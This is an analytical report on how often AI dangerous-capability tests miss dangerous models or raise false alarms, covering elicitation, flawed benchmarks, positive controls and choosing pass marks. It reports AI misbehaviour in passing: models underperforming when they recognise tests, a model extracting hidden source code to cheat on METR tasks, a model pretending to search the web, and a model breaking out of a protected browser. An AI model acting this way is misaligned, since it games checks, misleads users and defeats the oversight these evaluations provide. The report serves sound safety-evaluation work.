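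The starkest example of the effect of tools is still GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% on a class of software flaws, cited by Barnett and Thiergart. Newer comparisons are harder to interpret. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) combined public coding results and estimated that a model kept about 69% of its performance without good tools and 53% with weaker scaffolding, the software that guides a model through a long task. But the model also changed in both comparisons, so some of the drop probably came from the weaker model.

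The problem is worse in academic research, which is their main subject. In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the leading model of the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. The gap was only 3.52 points for papers that stated when they tested the models. Only 21.2% of papers on reasoning models disclosed whether the model's reasoning mode was on. A developer testing its own new model is at least testing the right one, but a regulator who relied on published studies could easily underestimate what current models can do.

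The share of dangerous models that a test misses depends both on how much of a model's ability the test brings out and on how far the dangerous models are above the pass mark. A test that brings out only 70% of a model's ability therefore doesn't necessarily miss 30% of dangerous models.

Suppose testers flag any model that scores 50 or more, and weak elicitation lowers every model's score by 20 points. A dangerous model that could have scored 90 scores 70 and is still flagged, but one that could have scored 60 scores 40 and passes. If the true scores of dangerous models are spread evenly between 50 and 100, the miss rate is 40%. The same 20-point drop gives a miss rate of 100% if their true scores all lie between 50 and 60, which could happen if each new model is only slightly better than the last.

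If testers knew that the gap was exactly 20 points, they could fix the problem by lowering the pass mark to 30. But they seldom know the size of the gap, so they have to guess, and they will miss dangerous capabilities if they guess too low or raise false alarms if they guess too high.

The difference in effort between testers and the people who would misuse the model also matters. A tester who spends 100 million tokens on every attempt is working harder than most amateurs would, though perhaps not harder than a government would.

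### Running out of hard tasks

Even with good elicitation, testers need tasks that are hard enough. AISI has a set of shorter cyber tasks, the longest of which takes a human 12 hours. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved the longest ones nearly every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so the institute couldn't tell how quickly the two models would become unreliable on longer tasks. If a regulator had set the danger level at 40-hour tasks, AISI could not have told from these tests whether either model had reached it.

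*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of this problem. It puts danger on a single scale, gives the tests at each level a detection rate, and calculates the chance that testers never notice that models have crossed a danger threshold. In one example, with fairly weak tests that were equally sensitive at every level, that chance was just under 10%. It rose to 40% if the tests became much less sensitive shortly above the threshold, and to more than 80% if the threshold was above the point where sensitivity dropped.

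Those numbers are illustrative, but the model shows that a miss may be temporary. With the weaker tests in the first case, the testers noticed the crossing an average of 1.5 steps of AI progress late. They would have passed one or two dangerous models before flagging a later one. Such a miss does less harm if the developer can withdraw the earlier models, which it can't do once it has published their weights.

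### Faulty tasks and scoring

A model can also fail a test despite doing the task correctly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The benchmark measures general coding ability, not a particular danger, but OpenAI tracks progress on such work as part of its framework for managing severe risks.

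The company chose 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the automated checks required details that a correct solution didn't need. One check required a function name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the checks tested for features that nobody had asked for.

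The 59.4% is a share of only the problems the engineers reviewed, which were ones o3 had trouble solving. The flawed ones make up about 16% of all 500 problems in the benchmark, so they could lower a capable model's score by about 16 points at most.

A second problem pushes scores in the opposite direction. All the models OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fixes or details of some problems word for word, which means they had seen those problems in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently with the help of what it had memorized. A developer can't tell from the final score how much the two errors cancel out.

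OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. The best models had already reached 80.3%, so they must have been passing some of the broken tasks. This may be partly because some checks are too lenient to detect an incomplete solution. That was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to human reviewers, and in 4.1% according to OpenAI's review with AI agents. On a test for dangerous capabilities, lenient checks like these would cause false alarms, while misses would come from checks that are too strict.

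The rule for scoring can matter even more than the tasks. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts:

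| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | — |

With a pass mark of 40 hours, the model would pass under the first rule and fail under the other two. METR considers none of these figures robust. It instead used the general trend in AI and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to judge that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of competing models.

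METR's usual rule makes sense for software engineering, since a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. In a test of hacking, the same rule could cause evaluators to miss a dangerous capability, because breaking into the scoring system demonstrates the skill being tested.

### Checking predictions after release

Researchers have checked the predictions of one kind of pre-release test against what happened after the release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted how often the new model misbehaved in each of 20 ways, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about the tools it had used. After the release,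 they ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the real results. They also ran the analysis retrospectively for three earlier releases, and the whole study covers about 1.3 million conversations. Using real conversations also helps because models can usually recognize ordinary tests and may underperform when they do.

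The method correctly predicted 84% of the time whether a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common, counting only those whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time and the prompts 54%.

The predicted frequencies were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The worst error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they may be able to fix. However, the method did no better on average than assuming that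 GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model.

Errors of this size would greatly affect a capability test's miss rate. A tester who expects a dangerous model to answer harmfully once in 100 prompts might use 299 prompts, for a miss rate of 5%. If the true frequency is one-fifth of that, or once in 500 prompts, the same test has a miss rate of 55%.

But the study is about behavior, not capability. It covers ordinary users, and someone determined to misuse a model would write different prompts and keep trying. The researchers could check their predictions because common misbehavior shows up soon after a release and a grader can recognize it. There are no equivalent records of how many people a model has enabled to build a weapon.

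This method can also miss rare disasters. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would probably miss. The probability of missing it is about 90%, using the formula (1 − q)^n.

### Measuring misses with positive controls

Testers can measure β directly with *positive controls*, which are models known to have the capability. They run the whole procedure on each control, with the usual elicitation, number of attempts and pass mark, and preferably without knowing which models are the controls. The share of controls that pass is an estimate of the miss rate.

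According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that could serve this purpose, but almost none report how often their tests detect them. Kaur argues that without this detection rate, nobody can say how much evidence a clean result provides.

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 7.6%, the limit in the high-stakes example, a tester would have to run 38 different controls and flag every one. With ten controls and no misses, the true rate could still be as high as 26%. Running the same control 38 times wouldn't be enough, because it would show only how reliably the test catches one model.

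Controls also have to resemble the models that testers worry about. A model deliberately trained to be dangerous may be far above the threshold and unusually easy to catch, which would make the measured miss rate too low.

For some narrow abilities, testers can already use a model known to have the ability as a control. Mythos Preview can certainly finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack, so testers could run it again with fewer tokens or weaker tools and count how often they would have missed that ability. This would measure how well a more limited test predicts success on the simulation, but not how often tests miss the ability to attack real companies, which may have active defenders and security software that the simulation lacks.

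### Plausible miss rates for each type of test

Testers catch a dangerous model only if the task measures the dangerous capability, they bring out the model's full ability, the model succeeds in at least one attempt, and they score the success correctly. Suppose, for illustration, that these things happen with probabilities of 90%, 85%, 97% and 95%. If they are independent, all four happen for about 70% of dangerous models, so testers miss about 30%, even though no single step fails more than 15% of the time.

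The ranges below are based on the available evidence and some judgment. Where the last column says "calculated", the range includes only misses caused by too few prompts, attempts or participants. Weak elicitation or a poorly chosen task would raise it.

| Type of test | Plausible miss rate | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 520 prompts, harm rate of 1 in 100 | 0.5% to 20% | Calculated; the harm rate is assumed, and the high end allows for similar prompts |
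| 520 prompts, harm rate of 1 in 1,000 or less | 60% to nearly 100% | Calculated; the harm rate is assumed |
| Simulated network attack, ten attempts, 100 million tokens | Under 1% to 50% | Calculated from one model's results on one simulation; about 3% at the observed success rate |
| The same attack, one attempt | 35% to 93% | Calculated from the same results |
| The same attack, under 30 million tokens | Nearly 100% | Measured on several models, but only for this simulation |
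| Human trial with 75 people in each group | 6% to 50% | Calculated; assumes that the model at least triples a 5% success rate |
| Written test of dangerous knowledge | 1% to 15% | Judgment |
| Expert red-teaming | 10% to 50% | Judgment |

The range for written tests is low because a model that can guide someone through laboratory work can usually answer textbook questions correctly too.

For red-teaming, the low end of the range is the miss rate in Kaur's illustration of a good exercise. The high end is a guess at the miss rate a hurried team might have with an unfamiliar model, and it would be hard to refute an expert who put it at 30% or 70%.

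## How often do capability tests raise false alarms, and when are more of them worth accepting?

A flag is a false alarm if the model would not give anyone the dangerous ability, even if it can answer virology questions better than most virologists.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, defines dangerous capability as the potential to cause harm. Whether harm follows also depends on where the model is running, what the user intends and whether a filter blocks the output. These factors belong in D, the loss from a release, not in the error rate. A flag is therefore correct if the model could enable an attack, even if nobody attempts one.

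Models that score high on capability tests are often far from dangerous. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), experts graded an Amazon model's answers to 120 questions on synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems. Its direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. The evaluators concluded that the model had an ability "necessary but not sufficient" for Amazon's critical biological threshold, so accuracy alone would have been a poor reason to flag the model.

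In a later experiment, reported in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with a little scientific training to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks on paper. Some had a model's help and others had only a search engine, and the experts who graded the plans didn't know which. Instructions written with the model's help sometimes earned expert-level ratings across the four domains, but the experiment confirmed a material improvement over the search engine only for radiological attacks. A tester who relied on the quality of the instructions would have flagged the model in domains where the comparison found no such improvement. The comparison might have missed a real effect, though, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone could carry out the plans.

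### Easy tests and late warnings

In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, a 2024 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Righetti argues that a bad score on tests of this kind is reassuring but a good one proves little. He imagines the head of an AI company whose model does well at a biology quiz. Skeptics object that anyone could have looked up the answers, so the company commissions questions a search engine can't answer. The model does well again, and the skeptics point out that knowing facts isn't the same as fixing a failed experiment. If the model can do that too, a beginner might still not know what to ask it.

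An easy test has a low miss rate and a high false-alarm rate. Suppose these are 2% and 60%, and the prior probability that a model is dangerous is 10%. A pass lowers that probability to about 0.6%, while a flag raises it only to about 15%.

The reassuring half of the argument is open to Barnett and Thiergart's objection that weak elicitation can hide what a model can do. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), current tests can't yet rule out a given harmful capability.

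Easy tests also become less useful as models improve. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests released in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview could correct 75% of the errors in LAB-Bench's laboratory instructions, close to the 79% that human experts managed with internet access. Once every new model does well on a test, the test flags safe and dangerous models alike, so its results can no longer change a decision.

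Harder tests can reduce false alarms, and companies have repeatedly adopted them. But they also miss dangerous models that aren't quite good enough to succeed at them, so the warning comes later. Righetti worried that models might match experts on every existing test by 2025 or 2026 while decision makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive precautions.

He proposed agreeing in advance on a test that would justify them. In his "gold standard" trial, beginners would each get $50,000, three months and a space like a garage laboratory to try to make a fairly harmless virus. Half would have AI models and half only the internet. They would have to buy their own equipment and get past suppliers' customer checks. A discussion of the Planned Obsolescence post points out that if both groups did well, the AI wouldn't be making the difference. In that case the world would be in some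 danger, but flagging the model would be a false alarm.

A trial like this is slow, so a developer could run an easy test on every model and hold the trial only for the models it flags, withholding or restricting those models during the trial.

### What the laboratory trial can settle

Active Site's laboratory trial is the closest anyone has come to this proposal, and Righetti was one of its senior authors. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 4 of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%) completed all three core tasks.

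Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five laboratory tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but even that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

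Participants in the trial could use Claude Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 from August 7, 2025. The developers of both models had imposed extra biological safeguards without being sure the models needed them. The safety classifiers were off during the trial, so it tested what the models could do without them. If the models really were no help to novices, the developers' precautionary flags were false alarms.

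But the trial was too small to establish that. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. They calculated that, with the much lower rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. For a tripling of the odds, the chance was 73%.

By Bayes' rule, someone who thought before the trial that there was a 50% chance the models were dangerous should lower that estimate to about 40% if "dangerous" means doubling a novice's odds, or to about 22% if it means tripling them. This calculation counts only the fact that the difference wasn't significant at the 5% level. Both estimates are well above the chance of danger at which the decision maker in the high-stakes example would withhold a model.

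The trial's conditions add uncertainty in both directions. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials or set anything up, so the trial didn't test whether AI helps with those stages or whether novices would get stuck there anyway. Participants may also have used the AI badly. Four in ten never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. However, people who used the models more were not detectably better at growing cells, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

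AI helps novices far more with computer tasks than with laboratory work. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score, and the models alone often did better than the novices using them. A developer who flagged models on this evidence would be assuming that gains on computer tasks carry over to laboratory work, which Hong and colleagues' trial doesn't support.

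The trial also can't confirm that the flags were correct. Completion was no higher with AI, and the pooled estimate is compatible with AI giving no help. Even a precise estimate of 1.4 wouldn't show that the flags were correct, because OpenAI's threshold is whether a model could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm", and nobody has said how large an improvement is meaningful.

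### When developers could not rule out the danger

Anthropic raised the first of these flags in May 2025, when it gave Claude Opus 4 its ASL-3 safeguards, a package of protections against misuse and theft. According to the company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it did this because it could not rule out that the model needed them. It was still evaluating the model and reserved the right to go back to the weaker safeguards. It did not flag a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, which it judged was not close to the threshold.

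OpenAI followed in July by treating ChatGPT agent as High for biology and chemistry. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that it had no definitive evidence for this classification. Its earlier models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that several small improvements could push a model over it even if no single one looked important. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in Fortune (2025), also admitted uncertainty but said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without the corresponding safeguards.

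The tests behind that decision show how much a flag can depend on the choice of test. On virology troubleshooting questions, every model OpenAI compared scored above the human average of 40%, including GPT-4o, which was over a year old. On open-ended questions about errors in laboratory protocols, every model scored below the median expert's 42%. A threshold of "as good as a human expert" would have flagged every model on the first test and none on the second.

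Seven outside specialists who each used ChatGPT agent for a few hours thought it could substantially help people with laboratory experience. They also thought inexperienced users would still need practical skills and that the model's mistakes could set a semi-experienced person back by months. OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High for biology in the same way, and in February 2026 it began treating models as High for cybersecurity too.

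OpenAI resolved the doubt quickly only for GPT-6 Astra, which it moved from "cannot rule out" on August 7 to a firm Critical rating for cybersecurity on September 1. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only the goal.

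OpenAI's further tests provided the stronger evidence. Astra had a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did far better on it than the previous model. It also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

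The answer took only 25 days because testers can watch a model demonstrate a cyber capability on a computer. The biology threshold concerns what a novice could do in a laboratory with the model's help, and after more than a year nobody knows whether the 2025 flags were right.

### Why precautionary flags are not simply errors

Precautionary flags that never led to proof of danger can't all be counted as false alarms, partly because the absence of an attack is weak evidence that a flag was wrong. The developers released these models with safeguards that may have prevented an attack, and serious attacks would be rare even without safeguards.

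Another problem is that the count would give the share of *flags* that are false, not the share of *safe models* that the test flags, and the two can differ greatly. Also, a developer who writes "we cannot rule this out" is making a claim about probability. If the model had a 15% chance of being dangerous, flagging it could be sensible even if it later proves safe.

The evidence allows only rough ranges for the false-alarm rate:

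| Test | Plausible false-alarm rate | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Written test with an expert-level pass mark | 50% to nearly 100% | Judgment; older tests no longer separate recent models |
| Expert red-teaming | 10% to 50% | Judgment; the low end is the rate in Kaur's illustration |
| Simulated network attack | 5% to 40% | Judgment; real networks may have defenses that the simulation lacks |
| Human trial with a comparison group | 5% or less | Calculated for a model with no effect, at the 5% significance level |
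| Overall verdict that flags whatever the developer can't rule out | 30% to 90% | Judgment |

### Choosing the pass mark

Testers can accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, so a high false-alarm rate isn't necessarily a defect. They face this tradeoff whenever the two groups a test is meant to separate have overlapping scores. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* gives a medical example in which patients average 80 and healthy people average 60, but no cutoff separates them completely.

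Now suppose that AI models' scores on a capability test follow two normal, or bell-shaped, curves of equal width. Measure each score in standard deviations from the average safe model, so that safe models average 0 and dangerous ones average 2. This separation is an assumption for the example, since nobody has measured it for a real test. The tester flags every model that scores above a pass mark m. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, then

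α = 1 − Φ(m) and β = Φ(m − 2)

Putting the pass mark midway between the averages, at 1, makes both error rates 15.9%. In the high-stakes example, where R is 11.1, the test isn't worth running with that pass mark. The expected loss is 1.73 before the cost of the test and 1.78 after it, compared with 0.9 for withholding every model.

To find the best pass mark, imagine lowering it slightly. The tester catches a few more dangerous models and flags a few more safe ones, in proportion to the heights of the two curves at that score. Each extra unit of β avoided is worth R units of α, because the quantity to minimize is Rβ + α. Lowering the mark therefore pays as long as R times the height of the dangerous curve exceeds the height of the safe curve. At the best mark the two are equal:

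height of dangerous curve / height of safe curve = 1/R

*The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation* explains that this ratio of heights is the likelihood ratio for one exact score. For these two curves it is e^(2m − 2). Setting that equal to 1/R and taking logarithms gives

m = 1 − ln(R)/2

With R at 11.1, the best pass mark is −0.2, slightly below the average score of a *safe* model. The results for several pass marks are:

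| Pass mark, m | False-alarm rate, α | Miss rate, β | Expected loss, including the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 5.07 |
| 1 (midway) | 15.9% | 15.9% | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 1.00 |
| 0 | 50% | 2.3% | 0.73 |
| −0.2 (best) | 58% | 1.4% | 0.71 |
| −1 | 84% | 0.1% | 0.82 |

The best pass mark flags more than half of all safe models, but using the test is still better than withholding every model. Testers don't have to find the best mark exactly, because with these curves, any mark that gives a false-alarm rate between about 35% and 94% makes the test worthwhile.

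Of 1,000 models with a 10% prior probability of being dangerous, the best mark would flag about 621, of which 523 (84%) would be false alarms. The test would still be useful, because the developer could release 377 safe models it would otherwise have withheld, along with only one or two dangerous ones.

A model that scores exactly −0.2 has a 0.99% chance of being dangerous, which matches the release threshold.

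### The curve behind the trade-off

All the pass marks together trace a curve across the square of false-alarm and miss rates. A mark so high that the tester flags nothing is in the top left corner, and one so low that the tester flags everything is in the bottom right. Between them, the curve sags toward the perfect test in the bottom left corner. It drops steeply at first, when a few extra false alarms prevent many misses, and then flattens out. A worthless test has no sag, only a straight diagonal. (Medical texts usually plot the detection rate instead of the miss rate, which turns the picture upside down, and call it an ROC curve.)

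The release and withhold lines have a slope of −1/R, and the best pass mark is the point where a line with that slope just touches the curve from below. When R is 11.1, the line is nearly flat and touches the curve far to the right, where false alarms are common. In the low-stakes example, R is only 0.2, so the line is steep and the best mark is 1.8. The test then flags 3.6% of safe models and misses 42% of dangerous ones. Its expected loss is 0.17, compared with 0.2 for releasing untested. The midway mark would raise the loss to 0.24, which is worse than releasing untested. The midway mark is therefore too lenient when stakes are high and too strict when they are low.

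The midway mark is right only when R is 1. Medical researchers often choose it unintentionally by using Youden's index, which is the detection rate plus the specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative) minus one. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* points out that maximizing this index implicitly weighs the two errors, and that the weights change with how common the disease is. At a prior of 10%, the index treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, whereas in the high-stakes example a miss is 100 times as bad.

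*Bayesian Receiver Operating Characteristic Estimation of Multiple Tests*, a study of tuberculosis in Chadian cattle, used the index but also tried a formula with explicit costs. Dividing that formula by 1 − p gives Rβ + α, the quantity that AI testers should minimize.

### Why fixed pass marks make testing look worse

The standard threshold formulas, which go back to Pauker and Kassirer, treat a test's error rates as fixed. Mungan (2026), in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that this is a mistake for any test with graded results, because the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease is. A physician who treats such a test as a fixed pass or fail will find it worthwhile over too narrow a range of disease probabilities, and will order it too rarely.

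The bias can be large. Given the stakes and test cost in the high-stakes example, a test with its pass mark fixed midway is worth running only if the prior is between about 0.25% and 4.7%. If the tester can choose the best mark for each prior, the range widens to about 0.15% to 37%. The example's prior of 10% is outside the first range but well inside the second.

An AI developer should therefore hesitate to reject a test just because its published error rates fail the break-even calculation. Those rates may be based on a pass mark chosen for another purpose, and the developer can use R to calculate a better pass mark before the test begins.

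### When scores barely separate the two groups

No pass mark can rescue a test on which safe and dangerous models score much the same. If the averages are d standard deviations apart, the best mark is d/2 − ln(R)/d. In the high-stakes example, where withholding every model loses 0.9, the results are:

| Separation, d | Best false-alarm rate | Best miss rate | Expected loss, including the test |
|---|---|---|---|
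| 1 | 97% | 0.2% | 0.94 |
| 1.5 | 80% | 0.9% | 0.87 |
| 2 | 58% | 1.4% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 24% | 1.1% | 0.38 |

At a separation of 1, the best policy is to flag nearly every model, which is about the same as withholding them all without testing, but with the added cost of the test. The test covers its cost only if the separation is more than about 1.35.

Bell curves may also understate how many dangerous models get very low scores. Moving the pass mark works in the example because very few dangerous models score below −0.2. But if testers completely fail to bring out what some dangerous models can do, those models will score like safe ones. If this happens to 5% of dangerous models, and the rest still average 2 above safe models, the saving compared with withholding everything falls from 0.19 to about 0.015, even with the best pass mark. Above about 5.6%, no pass mark makes the test worth running.

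## Do plausible error rates lie on one side of the break-even point?

The answer depends mainly on the stakes and on what would happen without the test. If the developer would release the model anyway, and the stakes are at least moderately high, a test is worth running at almost any plausible miss rate. If the developer would otherwise withhold the model, the plausible miss rates for biological tests fall on both sides of the break-even point, and those for a benchmark for a rare, catastrophic capability are far above it.

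### How other fields report a tipping point

Medical researchers often make this kind of comparison when patients drop out of a trial. They report how bad the missing results would have to be to overturn the conclusion, how bad those results might plausibly be, and why they think so.

Martinez, Rabe and colleagues did this in *Reduced All-Cause Mortality in the ETHOS Trial* (2021) for a year-long trial of inhalers in 8,509 people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a serious lung condition. The death rate with a three-drug inhaler was about half the rate with one of the two-drug inhalers. But the researchers didn't know whether 384 patients had survived the year. If enough of the missing patients on the three-drug inhaler had died, its advantage might not have been real.

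In the original data, the advantage would have lost statistical significance if the death rate on the three-drug inhaler had been six or seven times higher after patients withdrew than before. About 1.4% of that group had died, so the rate after withdrawal would have been roughly 9% a year, which is high but conceivable if the sickest patients left. The researchers then searched public records, contacted relatives and clinics, and learned what had happened to 354 of the 384 missing patients. With only 30 still missing, the death rate would have had to rise more than 227-fold for the advantage to lose significance. At that rate, over 90% of patients would have died within a year, which Martinez and colleagues reasonably call "a highly unlikely scenario".

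The estimated reduction in the risk of death barely changed, from 46% to 49%. The conclusion became much more reliable because it depended less on missing data.

Analysts also have to say which conclusion they are trying to overturn. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* uses a simulated study in which some patients never return a questionnaire about their health. The treatment's estimated benefit would disappear if the missing patients in the treatment group were 7.2 points worse than predicted, but it would stop being statistically significant at only 4.7 points. Patients who responded and patients who didn't differed by 4 to 6 points on the information available. That whole range is below 7.2 points, but 4.7 falls inside it. For an AI test, the conclusion in question is that the test is worth running.

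Regulators use break-even analysis when they know what a rule will cost but can't quantify its benefits. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, argues that the method works best if an agency can find at least a lower or upper bound for the unknown quantity. If it can't, it may be able to compare the case with one that already has a value. Otherwise it can only state the conditions under which the rule would be justified. For an AI test, an upper bound on the miss rate could be enough.

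The US rule on preventing sexual abuse in prisons is an example of this. According to the Department of Justice's *Regulatory Impact Assessment*, full compliance would cost about $468.5 million a year. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the rule would break even if it reduced the number of victims by about 1,671 a year. In a simplified version of the case, Sunstein assumes at least 160,000 prison rapes a year, so a reduction of about 1% would be enough to break even.

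Airport body scanners are harder to judge. *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), a rule from TSA, the US agency that runs airport security, calculates that the scanners would cover their cost if they prevented one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years, depending on the size of the aircraft. With costs of about $205 million a year, this implies a direct loss of $1.1 billion to $4.8 billion per attack. TSA argues that scanners deter attackers, but its summary of costs and benefits doesn't estimate how many attacks there would be without them, so the reader has nothing to compare the break-even rate with.

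### How good would a real test have to be?

With a false-alarm rate of 10% and a relative test cost of 5%, the highest tolerable miss rates are:

| Stakes ratio, R | Break-even miss rate, β\* | Limit if the developer would otherwise release | Positive controls needed to show that a test meets β\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | None | None | — |
| 0.2 | 25% | 25% | 11 |
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 2 |
| 10 | 8.5% | 98.5% | 34 |
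| 100 | 0.85% | 99.85% | 351 |
| 1,000 | 0.085% | 99.985% | 3,523 |

The last column shows how many different controls a tester would have to flag without a miss to be 95% confident of meeting the limit.

At R = 0.1, false alarms and the cost of testing cause more loss than releasing the model untested, so even a test that caught every dangerous model would not help. At R = 0.2, the test has to catch three in four dangerous models, which a competent red-team exercise might do. At R = 1, it has to catch only one in six.

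The requirements then become severe. At R = 10, the test can miss no more than about one dangerous model in 12. A large human trial might meet that limit if the model has a big effect on novices. At R = 100, the limit is about one in 118, and proving that a test meets it would require 351 different dangerous models, which nobody is likely to have. At R = 1,000, the proof would require more than 3,500.

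When R is above 1, the column for a developer who would otherwise release the model matters mostly to outsiders, such as a regulator who doubts that the developer would withhold an untested model.

### A harm that appears in hundreds of trials

Suppose a dangerous model answers harmfully once in 100 prompts, and the developer flags any model that gives a harmful answer to at least one of 520 test prompts. The plausible miss rate is 0.5% to 20%. The high end allows for prompts that are variations on each other. If a safe model answers harmfully once in 5,000 prompts, the false-alarm rate is about 10%.

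The stakes vary a lot between common harms, so it is easier to ask which stakes would justify testing. With a relative test cost of 5%, the case for testing is clearest when R is between about 0.19 and 4.25, because every miss rate in the plausible range is then acceptable, whether the developer would otherwise release the model untested or withhold it. At R = 10, testing is still clearly better than releasing the model untested, but only part of the plausible range is below the 8.5% limit for a developer who would otherwise withhold the model.

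At that point, the verdict depends on how varied the prompts are, which the developer can influence. Under Kaur's rough correction for similar prompts, which put the miss rate for 520 prompts at about 20%, a set of 2,100 would be equivalent to about 618 independent prompts and have a miss rate of 0.2%. The false alarm rate would rise, perhaps to 34%, but the limit on the miss rate at R = 10 would still be about 6%.

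The false-alarm rate depends on how often a safe model gives a harmful answer. If it does so once in 1,000 prompts instead of once in 5,000, the test flags 41% of safe models. If it does so once in 200, as in Kaur's main comparison, the test flags 93% of them and is close to useless. At these rates, the developer should tolerate a few harmful answers before flagging a model. For example, if the test uses 520 independent prompts and safe models answer harmfully once in 1,000, flagging a model at its second harmful answer instead of its first lowers the false-alarm rate from 41% to 9.6% and raises the miss rate only from 0.5% to 3.4%.

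The prompts may also be unrepresentative. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. A harm that ordinary users often run into might therefore be rare in the benchmarks. The benchmarks' designers intended the prompts to resemble those of determined attackers, and the comparison doesn't show whether they do.

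### Help for novices in biology

The middle estimates for a biological capability were a prior of 20% and a dangerous release ten times as bad as withholding a safe model, which gives R = 2.5. Many of the inputs were assumptions, so the results below show how the verdict depends on them and don't measure any real model's risk.

| Test | False-alarm rate | Relative test cost | Plausible miss rate | Limit if the fallback is to withhold | Limit if the fallback is to release |
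|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human trial that delays the release by four weeks | 5% | 50% | 6% to 50% | 18% | 78% |
| Human trial that causes no delay | 5% | 0.5% | 6% to 50% | 38% | 98% |
| Expert red-teaming, few false alarms | 10% | 13% | 10% to 50% | 31% | 91% |
| Expert red-teaming, many false alarms | 50% | 13% | 10% to 50% | 15% | 75% |
| Written test that flags half of safe models | 50% | 0.1% | 1% to 15% | 20% | 80% |
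| Written test that flags nearly all safe models | 90% | 0.1% | 1% to 15% | 4% | 64% |

If the developer would otherwise release the model, every range is below its limit, so any of these tests would be worth running. If the developer would otherwise withhold it, every range includes values above and below its limit, except that of the cheap written test, which stays below provided that the test flags no more than about 62% of safe models. This test rarely misses a dangerous model and costs almost nothing, and at these stakes those advantages outweigh many false alarms. But recent models do so well on the older written tests that the last row is probably more accurate.

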